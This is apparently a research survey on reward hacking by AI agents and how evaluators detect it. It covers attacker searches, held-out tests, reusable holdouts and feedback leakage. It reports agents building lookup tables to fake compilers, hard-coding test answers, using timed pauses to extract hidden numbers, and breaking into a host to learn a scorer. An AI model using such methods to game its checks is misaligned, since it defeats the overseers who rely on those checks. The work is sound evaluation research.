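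But a catalogue of exploits goes out of date quickly. After Zeng and colleagues separated the verifier from the agent, Opus 5 succeeded 18.3% of the time with the published exploits and 30.1% with no help, so a team that tested only those exploits would have underestimated what the model could do. The researchers also compared continuous attack and repair with a single repair based on up to 15 stored attacks per task, using the same checks to protect honest solutions. Code-reading attacks succeeded 83.3% of the time after the single repair and 63.1% after the continuous process. In the continuous process, the hacker attacked each repaired version and found weaknesses that the first collection of attacks had missed.

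Yao and colleagues found a similar gap when they looked for wrong patches that coding benchmarks had accepted. Their full audit examined every passing patch separately. Tests that another method wrote before seeing any patches caught only 9.9% of the patches the full audit rejected. Auditing up to three actual patches per task and running the resulting tests on all the others caught 72.4%. However, changing the check in this way also gives people more verdicts to dispute. Only about half of the patches this smaller audit rejected had also failed the full audit, a disagreement that Yao and colleagues attribute mainly to vague task descriptions.

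Such disputes can change the result greatly. On DeepSWE, one of these benchmarks, the full audit rejected 43.5% of passing patches, while Rajan confirmed only 0.9% of the 1,344 he tested as wrong. Rajan's stricter reviews probably explain more of this gap than the different sets of models the two samples came from. In his sample, 40% of the patches differed from the reference on a stated requirement, close to the other audit's figure, but his reviews then discarded nearly all of them. Anyone who publishes an attack rate should therefore also publish the rule for deciding what counts as wrong. The rule for counting tasks matters too, since the June and October hardening papers report 323 and 409 hackable environments from the same 3,632 successful attacks.

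Trends are hard to interpret when the attacker changes, but designers can correct for this by running both the old and new attackers on the current environment. Suppose last year's attacker exploited 30% of the tasks, the designers repaired the environment, and this year's attacker exploits 35%. If last year's attacker now exploits only 10%, the repairs worked against it and the new attacker is stronger. If it still exploits 30%, the repairs did not help against it. A fall to 10% may overstate how well the repairs work against other attackers, since the designers probably based them on that attacker's exploits.

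Designers can use both approaches. They can use the catalogue for routine reruns and, before each important verdict, run a new search with the strongest available attacker and publish the search budget. When they add a new exploit to the catalogue, they should also add a few mutations of it.

### How strong the attacker must be

The attacker has to find the exploits that training would find, and this doesn't necessarily take the strongest model. An agent in training may make a million attempts, so even a weak agent can find an exploit that a stronger attacker misses in three attempts. But a strong attacker that reads the verifier's code may find exploits that the agent would never try. On one KernelBench task, attackers with access to the code twice sabotaged the reference program to make their own programs look faster. No attacker without access did this in 49 attempts.

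Zhong and colleagues argue that an attacker from the same generation of models as the agent is unlikely to miss much, because similar training leads both to try similar things. This is plausible, but they did not test it on agents in training. Zeng and colleagues also leave testing during training to future work, and Ray's learner could only choose from a fixed list.

An experiment could show how strong an attacker needs to be. Researchers would run attackers of increasing strength on a set of environments, varying the number of attempts and whether the attacker sees the verifier's code, and record every exploit. They would then train agents in the same unrepaired environments, audit the rewarded rollouts, and calculate what share of the agents' exploits each attacker had already found. An attacker is strong enough when neither a stronger one nor more attempts would raise that share. To be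 95% confident that an attacker misses fewer than 5% of the agents' exploits, the researchers would need a random sample of 59 independent exploits, and the attacker would need to have already found all of them. The result would apply only to that kind of agent and environment, so they would have to repeat the experiment as models improve.

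## Which conditions to hold out

Designers can repair the exploits that an attacker finds, but an agent may have learned one that every attacker missed. To catch it, they test the agent under held-out conditions, which gave it no feedback during training. Designers can hold out at least five kinds of condition:

| Held out | Example for the web form | Exposes | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| New random draws | New contents and delays from the same generator | Memorised forms | Exploits that work on every form |
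| Equivalent rewrites | The same form with other field names | Answers tied to particular names | Exploits that don't depend on names |
| New combinations | A slow page and an optional field together | Methods that handle one feature at a time | Exploits that need only one feature |
| New settings | A slower network or another browser | Reliance on one fixed setting | Exploits that work in every setting |
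| A different scorer | A check of the customer database instead of the confirmation page | Work that satisfies only the training verifier | Errors that both scorers accept |

A held-out condition is useful if it breaks or exposes the exploit without breaking honest work. For example, an agent can still type nonsense into all five fields of a new form, but comparing the entries with the customer database reveals it.

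### Withholding a random sample of tests

Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025), in *EVILGENIE*, held out tests of the same kind as the visible ones. They gave coding agents 154 hard programming-contest problems from LiveCodeBench. Each agent had ten minutes and a folder with the problem, the test cases and the script that ran them, all of which it could edit. The researchers had removed a random 30% of the test cases, up to 10 per problem, without telling the agents.

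Three commercial agents made 462 attempts. Going by the paper's tables, 289 passed all the visible tests, and 14 of these (about 5%) failed a held-out test. Seven of the 14 were exploits, such as answers copied from the test file. The other seven were not exploits. Three used a rule of thumb that happened to fit the visible cases, three were correct but too slow, and one missed an unusual case.

The held-out tests also missed some bad solutions. Three times, Claude Code used a rule of thumb that passed every visible and held-out test because the problem's test cases covered too little. The held-out tests were a random sample of those test cases, so they had the same gaps.

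A language model that read the problem and the finished code did better. On problems with clear instructions, GPT-5 as judge raised one false alarm and missed no known exploit. But the comparison of judges contained only 12 exploits, about four of them on clear problems. Human reviewers also looked mainly at solutions that some method had flagged, so an exploit that every method missed would usually have counted as honest. Gabor and colleagues note that others have had less success with judges on larger programs.

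### Withholding combinations of features

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) uses 30 larger programming tasks. The reference solutions range from about 1,500 lines, for a program that reads a data format, to 110,000 lines, for the core of an operating system. The visible tests check one feature at a time, and the held-out tests combine the same features. In the database task, for example, separate visible tests cover joining tables, grouping rows and filtering the groups, while a held-out test may require all three in one query. On average, a task has 59 visible tests and 93 held-out ones.

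The researchers measured the gap

Δ = visible pass rate − held-out pass rate.

The agents passed nearly all the visible tests in most settings, but the gaps were large. Claude Code's gaps averaged about 43–48 percentage points with each of the three methods it used to search for better versions of its program. Longer tasks had larger gaps. The worst gap was 21 points on tasks with fewer than 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks with more than 25,000. However, the length of the reference solution explained only about a fifth of the variation.

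### Does the kind of test explain the difference?

EvilGenie and SpecBench address partly different questions. EvilGenie examines whether held-out tests catch exploits that a judge would miss, while SpecBench measures how far visible tests overestimate a program. Even so, the difference between a 5% failure rate and a gap of more than 40 points needs explaining.

One of SpecBench's database programs shows why the kind of test held out matters. The program had a separate routine for each feature and passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the held-out ones, because the grouping routine could not find columns that the joining routine had added. Holding out a random 30% of the single-feature tests would probably not have exposed this fault, since each routine worked on its own.

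Simpler tests are enough to catch other exploits. Asked to write a C compiler, the agent Codex ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the results in a 2,900-line table. Its "compiler" looked up each program in that table. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones, and any new programs would have exposed it.

Zhao and colleagues also added combination tests to the visible set, in one version making them about as difficult as the held-out tests. This made the two sets similar in kind, as in EvilGenie. If the gaps came entirely from the difference in kind, they should have nearly disappeared. The gap on the database task fell from 35 points to 9, but that drop amounts to only about three of the 11 held-out tests. The gap on the compiler task grew by 25 points, and on several other tasks it hardly changed.

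The length of the search may explain some of the rest. EvilGenie's agents had ten minutes for a short problem, while a SpecBench search typically took two to four hours. Two of SpecBench's three search methods also selected versions by their visible score. An earlier study by the same group, included in the SpecBench paper, suggests that long optimisation can open a gap between visible and hidden scores even without combination tests. Agents spent 100 steps improving programs for ten problems such as scheduling and packing, and saw their scores on a small public set of cases. In 46.8% of the optimisations, the public score rose without any gain on the full hidden set.

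The kind of test therefore explains part of the difference, but neither study shows how much. To find out, researchers would have to run both kinds of held-out test on the same programs.

### Exploits or harder tests?

Zhao and colleagues call Δ the "reward hacking gap" and treat any positive value as a sign that the agent gamed the visible tests. A simpler explanation is that combining features is harder, so weaker models are more likely to fail tests that require it.

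Several of their results fit the simpler explanation. Models with lower scores on a general test of knowledge had larger gaps. Deliberate exploits were rare among the programs the researchers classified. Showing the agents combination tests often didn't help, which suggests they lacked the ability rather than the incentive.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler under human supervision, without using SpecBench. The compiler passed 97.8% of SpecBench's visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones. Its developers could not have gamed visible tests they had never used, so the 14.5-point gap must have a cause other than gaming.

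Earlier in the run that produced the lookup table, Codex had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The search method discarded the compiler in favour of the table because the table had a higher visible score. The table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Harder tests can't explain the drop in the held-out score, because both programs faced the same tests.

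Comparing versions in this way separates the two explanations better than the final gap does. Suppose the visible score of an agent's program rises from 50% to 98% and its held-out score from 30% to 60%. The gap has grown from 20 points to 38, but the program has improved. If the held-out score falls as the visible score rises, selection by visible score has made the program worse. Designers should therefore publish both scores for each version. The gap alone is a fair measure of how much the visible tests overestimate a program, but it doesn't reliably show how often agents exploit those tests.

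### Random inputs that reveal nothing

New random inputs help only if the correct output depends on them. In KernelBench, the benchmark of programs for graphics processors, the verifier compares each program with a reference on random inputs. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* names two functions for which uniform random inputs reveal almost nothing:

- relu(x − 2) subtracts 2 from each number and replaces negative results with 0. If all the inputs lie between 0 and 1, the output is always 0.
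- mean(softmax(x)) turns n numbers into n positive numbers that add up to 1, then takes their average. The result is 1/n for any input.

A program that ignores its input and returns the constant passes on every seed, however hard the seed is to guess. For relu(x − 2), designers can change the input distribution so that more outputs are nonzero. A standard normal input exceeds 2 about 2.3% of the time, and an exponential input with a mean of 1 about 13.5%. For mean(softmax(x)), they have to change the task, because the output is the same for every input of a given length.

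The same 2025 audit found that KernelBench overestimated the share of correct programs by 31 percentage points, mainly because its random inputs varied only in their values, never in their shape or memory layout. The auditors asked a language model, o3-mini, to find flaws in a sample of programs and write tests for them, then checked the tests by hand and ran them on all the programs from an earlier project. KernelBench had accepted one program that read uninitialised memory whenever it had more parallel threads than elements to process. A smaller input would reveal that bug more reliably than new values would. The overestimate is therefore evidence for holding out settings as well as random draws.

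METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had already filtered out 43 KernelBench tasks, some because their outputs hardly changed between seeds. *KernelBench v0.1*, from Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab, patched the tasks that could be fixed and replaced the others. It reordered operations that cancelled each other out, such as a softmax after a global average, which always produced 1. It also changed tasks that carried information over from one call to the next, and enlarged those that ran too briefly to time properly. A new generator can draw inputs from several distributions, but the standard normal is still the default.

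Designers can check for the same problem by running a policy that ignores its input. For example, if every form has the same correct country, an agent that always selects that country will pass no matter how many new forms it is tested on.

### Checking one answer on two equivalent tasks

In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) held out a condition without running the model again. Each of their puzzles describes some trains, and the model must write a logical rule that explains which ones go east. A good rule might be that a train goes east if it has a red car. The usual verifier checks only whether the rule gives the right direction for every train in the puzzle, so a model can pass by listing the answers (train 0 goes east, train 1 goes west, and so on).

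The researchers check each answer on the original puzzle and on a copy with the trains and cars renamed. The red-car rule works on both, but the list fails on the copy because it has no train 0.

Models trained on rewards from verifiers (the GPT-5 family and the open model Olmo 3) produced such lists. GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Ministral, which were not trained this way, produced none. Across all models, the researchers found 40 lists in the ten easiest levels and 458 in the ten hardest. GPT-5-mini produced none at its low reasoning setting, 32 at medium and 84 at high. One of GPT-5's lists was worded as a rule, under which a train goes east if it has this particular car, or that one, and so on.

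This comparison between models doesn't prove that verifier rewards caused the lists, because the models differ in other ways. Helff and colleagues therefore trained two identical models and varied only the verifier. With the usual verifier, a gap between the scores on the original and renamed puzzles appeared midway through training and kept growing, while with the verifier that used renamed puzzles, the gap stayed near zero.

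Renaming misses shortcuts that don't use names. The renamed copy keeps the colours and other attributes, so a model could still list the exact attributes of each eastbound train. Testing on new trains that follow the same rule would expose such a list. All the evidence comes from one kind of puzzle, so it is unclear how well the method would work elsewhere.

*Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) tests verifiers by rewriting answers in equivalent forms. If a verifier accepts 1/2 as an answer, for example, it should also accept 0.5. Nobody has to label the rewritten answers, because the rewriting preserves their correctness. Designers can get 5,000 checks from 100 correct answers, 10 kinds of rewriting and 5 verifiers.

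### Does a leaky test suite harm training?

When a stricter scorer shows that training rewarded wrong work, the model may or may not have become worse. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment on this, run in July 2026. Zhang fixed the main analysis and the criteria before seeing the results. He trained two copies of a small coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, on the same 250 short Python tasks. One copy's reward came from the original tests, about three per task, and the other's came from about 105 automatically generated tests per task. Zhang repeated this with five seeds, for 400 steps each, and then scored both copies on 292 other tasks with generated tests.

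The original tests gave 8.37 percentage points more reward than the generated tests. On the held-out tasks, however, the copy of the model trained on the original tests ended only 0.20 points behind the copy trained on generated tests. The 95% upper limit on that difference was 0.75 points, half the 1.5-point margin that Zhang had set beforehand. If anything, the scoring favoured the second copy.

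A low-compute check before training predicted where the original tests would reward incorrect solutions. Zhang sampled 16 solutions per task from the untrained model and, among those that passed the original tests, calculated the share that failed the generated tests. On tasks where this share was above zero, 45.9% of the solutions rewarded in training failed the generated tests, compared with 2.1% on the other tasks.

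Training does not seem to have taught the model these errors. For 9 of 11 persistent errors, untrained models produced the same wrong output at least as often as the trained model did, among the solutions that passed only the original tests. The share of such solutions did not grow during training, nor did it grow over 800 steps in two other model families, although only one of those two experiments had enough data to rule out a modest rise.

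In Egashira's experiments, by contrast, a planted error did great damage. The word "python" earned the reward on every problem, so the model could rely on a single habit. In Zhang's experiment, a wrong program earned a reward only on its own task, which left little for the model to generalise. That probably accounts for much of the difference. Leaky tests could therefore do more harm where many tasks share a loophole, or where larger models train for longer. Zhang's claims cover only small models and short runs.

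### Scorers that played no part in training

The generated tests are one example of a different scorer, and a person or a language model can be another. Wan and colleagues surveyed about 150 verifiers for robots and found that the easier a verdict is to get, the less a high score generally reveals about the task. Training needs a huge number of scores, so it has to use ones that are easy to get. A held-out check may need only a few hundred, so designers can use a better scorer even if its scores are harder to get. In RoboArena, for example, people compare the behaviour of two robot policies without knowing which is which, and their preferences produce a ranking.

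Designers can also use a panel of scorers. If five scorers each miss 30% of exploits independently, only 0.3⁵, or 0.24%, of exploits get past all five. But false alarms also accumulate. If each scorer wrongly flags 2% of honest work, together they flag 9.6% of it. To deal with this, Gabor and colleagues had a person review any solution that one of five judges or another method had flagged.

The 0.24% figure assumes that the scorers fail independently, which is doubtful. If 10% of exploits fool every scorer for the same reason, the panel misses at least 10%, however many scorers it has. Mixing kinds of scorer may help. *Where the Verifier Fails* cites evidence that rule-based checkers and model judges fail in opposite directions, because the checkers misread the format of an answer and models learn to exploit the judges.

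In an exploratory follow-up, Zhang tested whether strong language models can recognise the errors in their own programs. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiMo-v2.5-Pro had to distinguish correct programs from wrong ones that had passed the original tests. The score was the chance that a judge rated a random correct program above a random wrong one, so guessing would score 50%. The judges scored 89% and 79% on programs by the small model, but only 62% and 64% on programs they had written themselves.

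Zhang then had each judge score the other's programs, to see whether a model is worse than an outsider at spotting its own errors. All four combinations of judge and author scored between 59% and 64%, which is too close to settle the question. Both judges found the stronger models' mistakes harder to spot, so a judge from another company did not clearly help. The result covers only two judges and one benchmark, but it suggests that the judges on a panel can miss the same errors even if the agent never trained on any of their scores.

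### Agents that recognise a test

An agent can behave differently in a test without predicting it. Suppose the validator's website always has "test" in its address. New seeds change the forms and delays but not the address, so an agent could submit once on that site and twice on slow pages elsewhere. A secret seed doesn't prevent this, because the agent doesn't need to know which form comes next.

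The clearest 2026 example is the Astropy patch in Rajan's audit. The patch looked for the names of test functions and would have worked whatever inputs those functions used. But Rajan had asked the model for exploits, so the patch shows that the exploit is possible, not that agents often use it unprompted. Gabor and colleagues also acknowledge that the agents could plausibly have detected they were being evaluated and changed their behaviour, but did not measure this.

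Even imperfect recognition of tests weakens a check considerably. Suppose an agent recognises 90% of tests, mistakes real use for a test 10% of the time, and never exploits the reward when it thinks it is in a test. It then exploits the reward nine times as often in real use as in the check. If 300 clean rollouts put an upper limit of 1% on the exploit rate in the check, the limit in real use is 9%.

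Designers can limit the effect by making tests hard to distinguish from real use. Let a be the highest accuracy with which anyone could tell the two apart, given equal numbers of each. For a frozen agent, the exploit rates in tests and in use can differ by at most 2a − 1. If they differed by more, an observer could beat a by guessing "real use" whenever the agent exploited the reward. With a = 55%, the difference is at most 10 percentage points. Designers can train a classifier to estimate a, but a cleverer agent might notice cues the classifier misses, so a could be higher than the estimate.

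Some held-out conditions avoid this problem because they are applied after the model has finished, so it cannot react to them. Helff and colleagues, for example, check a model's finished answer on a renamed puzzle. Designers can also apply a different scorer to rollouts recorded in ordinary use.

### What a held-out test may fairly require

Failure on a held-out condition counts against an agent only if the requirement it missed follows from the stated task. Designers may test the form agent with long names, slow pages and an unusual order of fields, but they should not fail it for using the wrong date format if neither the instructions nor the page specified one.

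SpecBench's held-out tests must not add requirements beyond those in the written specification and the visible tests, and a reference program has to pass all the held-out tests. The compiler task shows that it can be hard to judge whether a test adds a requirement. Of its 299 held-out tests, 61 check whether the compiler rejects invalid programs, such as one that calls a function with too many arguments. Almost all the failures of the compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote under supervision were on these 61 tests. It passed over 97% of the tests that combined features in valid programs.

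Rejecting invalid programs is part of the C language, so it is fair to require it of any C compiler. The failures therefore show a real defect. But they don't show that anyone gamed a test, because the compiler's developers had worked with a different test suite, which contained only valid programs.

Unfair tests can also lead agents to cheat. Nine of the EvilGenie problems had tests that contradicted the instructions or rejected some valid answers. For one input, any positive number paired with 1 is correct, but the test accepts only 20250126 and 1. The three agents hard-coded answers on 22–44% of these nine problems and on at most 2.1% of the other 145. On some of the nine, an agent could hardly pass without hard-coding.

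Stricter tests can also be wrong. Zhang examined all 2,821 solutions that were rewarded under the original tests but failed the generated ones. Only 47.57% were definitely wrong. Most of the others failed because a generated test was faulty, used inputs the task ruled out, required one particular convention or timed out. His first estimate was 68.84%, but it fell as he found more such cases. Designers who treated every failure as a wrong solution would have counted about twice as many as Zhang confirmed.

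Before using a held-out test, designers can ask someone to identify the part of the task it follows from. They can also run the test on several honest solutions by different people.

### An experiment to rank held-out conditions

These studies used different agents and tasks, so their results cannot rank the five kinds of condition. An experiment could do so in five steps:

1. Researchers choose tasks whose verifiers have known faults and build all five held-out conditions for each task, at similar cost.
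2. They train some agents on the faulty verifiers and others on corrected ones, starting from the same weak and strong models, and then freeze all of them.
3. They run every agent under every condition.
4. People who don't know the results audit a random sample of the rollouts, including those that no condition flagged.
5. For each condition, the researchers set the alarm threshold so that it flags 5% of honest agents, and then compare the shares of exploiting agents that the conditions catch.

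The agents trained on corrected verifiers show how often honest agents fail simply because a condition is harder. The random audit avoids a problem in EvilGenie, which counted mainly exploits that some method had already flagged. Each agent must also be new to all the conditions, because repeated use can reveal them.

Suppose one condition catches 60% of exploits and another 40%. There are ten pairs of conditions to compare, so the researchers divide the permitted 5% false-positive rate by ten. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, they would need about 160 independent exploits, drawn from separate tasks or training runs. They would need fewer if the two conditions tend to catch the same exploits.

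The researchers should also rank the conditions separately for each kind of exploit. New random draws could rank first overall just because most of the agents in the experiment had memorised answers, but those draws would still miss a database program whose features work only one at a time.

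## How quickly a hidden check is learned

A held-out condition may not stay held out. Each verdict gives an agent's developer some information about the check, and after enough verdicts an agent can pass without having improved. The developer can keep submitting agents until one passes by luck, or the agent or its developer can use feedback from failed attempts to adapt to the hidden cases. Somebody can also get hold of the cases, the answers or the scoring code. Luck is the easiest of these to correct for, while a single leak can ruin the check.

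### Lucky retries

An agent that breaks the declared limit in 1% of its rollouts has a 4.9% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of passing a fresh check of 300 rollouts. If the developer submits it 20 times and the tester draws new rollouts each time, it has a 63% chance (1 − 0.951²⁰) of passing at least once.

If the tester knows that there will be at most k attempts, the earlier correction for many tests applies, with k as the number of tests. To exclude a violation rate p, an attempt then needs

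n = ln(k / 0.05) / −ln(1 − p)

rollouts without a violation. For p = 1%:

| Attempts allowed | Clean rollouts needed in one attempt |
|---|---|
| 1 | 299 |
| 20 | 597 |
| 1,000 | 986 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,673 |

Allowing for a million attempts raises the number of rollouts required less than sixfold, so guarding against luck takes relatively little extra testing when the tester knows k and draws new rollouts every time. If the agent doesn't change between attempts, the tester can also pool the results. Twenty attempts contain 6,000 rollouts, in which this agent would have about 60 violations, and these still count even if the twentieth attempt has none.

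### How much one failure reveals

Suppose the tester keeps a single hidden set of 300 forms. An agent fails the check, and its developer submits a revised version. How closely the developer could have fitted the revision to those forms depends on what the tester disclosed after the failure.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, bound this by counting. If the feedback can take only m values, a given method of revising the agent can produce at most m revisions. The tester can therefore treat the original and all the possible revisions as a list of agents fixed in advance, and apply the earlier correction for choosing among them.

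| Feedback after the failure | Possible agents | 95% limit on the violation rate if the revision passes |
|---|---|---|
| "Failed" | 2 | 1.2% |
| The number of violations | 301 | 2.9% |
| Which rollouts had violations | 2³⁰⁰ | 51% |

With no earlier attempt, the limit would be 0.99%. The last row is a worst case, in which the developer teaches the agent to behave well on exactly the forms that the tester listed. A developer who uses the same list to find and repair the bug may produce a sound agent, but passing the old forms is no longer good evidence that the agent is sound.

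### Rebuilding hidden answers from scores

While building EdgeBench, Zhu and colleagues saw agents use detailed feedback to work out hidden answers. They treated these cases as faults and revised or excluded the affected tasks. In a task about the flow of fluid behind a cylinder, the judge returned the absolute error on each hidden case, which is enough to find the answer. If a guess of 0 has an error of 3, the hidden number is 3 or −3, and a second guess of 3 shows which. The agent treated the errors as equations and reconstructed the hidden targets over more than 400 submissions. Its lookup table then scored a perfect 1.000, while the best submission that modelled the physics scored 0.165.

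The simulated walker that did well only on its one judged episode had adapted to a reused seed. In another run of that task, the agent searched directly for a small hand-written controller that would score well under the judge's formula. The developers switched to hidden sets of seeds, made feedback less detailed, limited the number of submissions and imposed waiting periods between them. They don't claim that these changes stop every such attack.

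Agents can also learn the preferences of a language model that acts as judge. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an automatic optimiser that rewrote the instructions for a model whose explanations were graded by a judge. The judge gave heavy weight to certain keywords, and the optimiser exploited this by making every explanation open with a fixed passage full of them. The people who tuned the judge had a similar problem. They adjusted it until it agreed with human labels 80% of the time on 15 directories, but it agreed only 51.9% of the time on the full suite of 54 repositories.

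The number of attempts needed varies widely. Ray's searches, which received only the reward, found planted exploits within four tries, while the fluid task took over 400 submissions. A submission limit that protects one check may be far too high for another.

### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues designed an algorithm called Thresholdout, which lets people test many ideas on the same hidden set without overfitting to it. It uses two sets of cases from the same source: a training set, which the analyst can study freely, and the hidden set. The analyst submits a function that gives each case a score between 0 and 1, such as whether a program handles that case correctly. Thresholdout then works as follows:

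1. It calculates the function's average score on each set.
2. If the two averages differ by less than a threshold, to which it adds random noise, it confirms that the training average is about right and reveals nothing else.
3. If they differ by more, the analyst has overfitted to the training set. Thresholdout returns the hidden average with noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

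(The paper's introduction says that step 3 returns the training average, which must be a slip, since the analyst could calculate that without help.)

The noise comes from differential privacy, a technique for publishing statistics so that no single record has much influence on the output. The analyst can't learn much about a hidden case from an answer that hardly depends on it. For n independently drawn hidden cases, the number of queries can grow exponentially with n, as long as the number of overfitted queries grows no faster than n². *The Generic Holdout* (2018), which proposes an alternative, describes this quadratic limit as a weakness.

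The limit may be hard to avoid. Dwork and colleagues cite proofs that no efficient algorithm can accurately answer more than about n² such queries from an adversary who knows the true distribution and adapts to the answers. The proofs rest on assumptions from cryptography. These limits are rates of growth that leave out constants, so they don't mean that a set of 300 forms could withstand 90,000 overfitted queries.

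### The Ladder

Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt's paper *The Ladder* (2015) addresses the same problem in machine-learning competitions, where entrants repeatedly submit predictions and a public leaderboard shows their scores on hidden cases. It describes how an entrant can climb the leaderboard without learning anything about the task.

Suppose the hidden set has 300 yes-or-no questions. The entrant submits 300 sets of random answers, flips every answer in each set that scores below half, and takes a majority vote on each question. Each set now agrees with the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, and the vote adds up these small advantages. The combined answers would score about 79% on the leaderboard and 50% on new questions.

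The Ladder algorithm shows a new score only if a submission beats the best announced score by more than a step the organisers choose, such as 0.05. It rounds the new score to a multiple of that step. For any other submission, it shows the old best score again, so most of the random submissions would give the entrant no new information.

Blum and Hardt prove that after k submissions on n hidden cases, the announced best score is, with high probability, within an error of order

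(log(kn) / n)^(1/3)

of the true best score. Because k appears only inside a logarithm, ten times as many submissions barely increase the error.

The counting argument from Dwork and colleagues helps explain this. With a step of 0.05, the leaderboard can change at most 20 times, which limits how many different histories an entrant could see. The table assumes 1,000 submissions and 10,000 hidden yes-or-no questions.

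| Feedback on each submission | Possible histories | Largest overestimate of any score, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| None until the end | 1 | 0.02 |
| The Ladder, step 0.05 | 5 × 10⁴¹ | 0.07 |
| Pass or fail | 5 × 10³⁰⁰ | 0.19 |
| Exact score | about 10⁴⁰⁰⁰ | 0.68 |

The Ladder figure is for scores before rounding. These are all worst-case limits, and known attacks may fall well short of them. For example, the majority vote would gain only about 0.10 with exact scores. The limits also depend heavily on the number of hidden cases. With 300 cases instead of 10,000, the Ladder's limit would be 0.42, which is too large to be useful.

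### When the score is a training reward

The assumptions behind both algorithms mostly fail when an agent trains on the hidden score as its reward. The proofs assume that hidden cases influence the analyst only through the algorithm's answers. But an agent has to see a form to fill it in, and training then adjusts the agent using both that form and its reward. Training may also use millions of rewards, and it reinforces whatever behaviour raises them, so overfitting could quickly exhaust Thresholdout's budget.

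The Ladder would also make a poor reward because it would return the same number for most rollouts. A model learns little from identical rewards, as happened with the outcome-only verifier in the experiment by Arunkumar and colleagues.

A validator fits the assumptions much better. It can test a frozen agent between training runs, withhold the rollouts from the developers, and release only a confirmation or a rounded score. If a program generates the forms, the cases are also independent draws from one source, which they might not be if people wrote them.

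Even then, the two algorithms protect only against overfitting to the sample. An agent that earns full reward for typing nonsense into every field earns it on hidden and visible forms alike. Its average rewards on the two sets match, so Thresholdout would confirm its score.

### One seed for feedback and another for the grade

Budanaz and colleagues use a simpler remedy in HPCAgent-Bench. While an agent rewrites a program to make it faster, it can call a scoring tool that tests the program on inputs from one secret seed. The final grade uses inputs from a second secret seed, and the two sets of inputs don't overlap. Overfitting to the first set therefore doesn't improve the final grade unless the same changes also help on the second set.

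One agent tried to extract two numbers that the judge kept secret, using a scoring tool that returns only the program's speedup. The right way to rewrite the program depended on these numbers. The agent submitted code that paused for a time calculated from them, so it could work them out from the reported speedup. The final grade used a different seed, and the agent's final program was about as fast as the original. A single number can evidently reveal more than designers intend if the agent controls what goes into it.

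Repeated inputs were much easier to exploit. When the researchers deliberately fixed the inputs, one program that summed a list of numbers appeared 5,309 times faster than the original because it had stored its earlier result. It was 20 times faster on new inputs.

The benchmark has three submission modes:

- open submission, with unlimited use of the scoring tool and unlimited submissions for the final grade;
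- single submission, with unlimited use of the scoring tool and one submission;
- blind submission, with no scoring tool and one submission.

The researchers compared blind runs with the other two modes on 40 small loop programs. They also compared blind runs with single submission on 40 scientific programs. The table pools results from several models and programming languages.

| Blind compared with | Speedup | Tasks solved | Token cost |
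|---|---|---|---|
| Open, loop programs | 12% lower | 6.2 points fewer | 1.69 times lower |
| Single, loop programs | 14% lower | 5.6 points fewer | 1.42 times lower |
| Single, scientific programs | 19% lower | 8.3 points fewer | 1.78 times lower |

The differences in speedup and token use were all statistically significant, but the difference in tasks solved was significant only in the middle row. Feedback from the scoring tool therefore helped the agents write faster programs, but they used more tokens. Extra submissions did not help. With single submission, the two models tested in both modes reached 0.98 and 0.97 times their speedup with open submission, which the researchers classed as equivalent.

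These results favour single submission, which the researchers recommend for comparing agents. It keeps the useful feedback and uses the final seed only once per agent. However, the comparisons don't measure how far the agents overfitted to the first seed. That would require scoring the same programs under both seeds.

### When the environment gives the check away

Two seeds don't help if the agent can see how the inputs are made. In one HPCAgent-Bench task, the program had to find the first number in a list that was greater than a given value. The agents could read an input generator that always put the only such number in the same part of the list. Twelve final programs searched that part first. They would have passed with any seed for that generator, but failed when the judge used a different generator that added an earlier match.

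Feedback messages can also reveal a check. Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026), in *Avalon-M1*, trained groups of agents in 147 environments and audited the environments throughout the run. SWE-rebench V2, an open collection of programming tasks, returned the name and result of every hidden test after each failed submission. In total, 60 environments returned some form of the reference answer, usually in feedback text, error messages or data attached to a tool's output. The researchers changed the feedback to include only correctness, scores and counts.

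When the researchers closed one leak, the agents often found another. In the OpenSWE programming tasks, the agents could at first find the official fixes in the code's stored history. After the researchers removed that history, agents in 24 of 66 sessions downloaded the code or the fix from the internet instead. Those sessions scored an average of 0.58, compared with 0.05 for the others.

Varying the test cases helps only if the variation is large enough. In another environment, agents had to write a C compiler. To catch compilers that had stored the answers, the environment also tested them on copies of the public test programs with only the names and spacing changed. One agent built a lookup table that ignored names and spacing, and it matched all 518 altered programs. The table scored 1,247, while the best genuine compiler scored 289. Rewriting the programs more thoroughly made the table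 miss 98.6% of them, and the researchers regard newly generated programs as the complete solution.

Agents can exploit a disclosed answer quickly. In *Chasing the Public Score*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2026) had a simulated user repeatedly ask coding agents for a higher score on a public test set whose answers were in the agents' workspace. In a pilot with ten runs, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 always reached 100% on the public set, while their accuracy on a hidden set stayed near 81%. On average, GPT-5.4 first used the public answers in round 1.4 and Opus in round 3.6.

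In the main experiment, with 34 tasks and 13 agents, 403 of the 1,326 runs exploited the public answers. In further tests, more insistent requests moved the average first exploit from round 19.7 to round 4.1, while an explicit ban cut the share of exploiting runs from 100% to 8.3%. How quickly agents exploit a check therefore depends on the instructions as well as the leak.

### Does secrecy make a check a target?

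In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR investigated the agents' behaviour and reported in August that they seemed to have attacked mainly to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

This suggests that a hidden scorer can itself attract an attack, because an agent that doesn't know how it will be scored can gain by finding out. The pauses in HPCAgent-Bench were a small attempt of the same kind. Zarov and colleagues also saw agents probe the underlying platform in 25 environments, for example by trying to shut down the software that ran their commands, but found no case of an agent obtaining login credentials.

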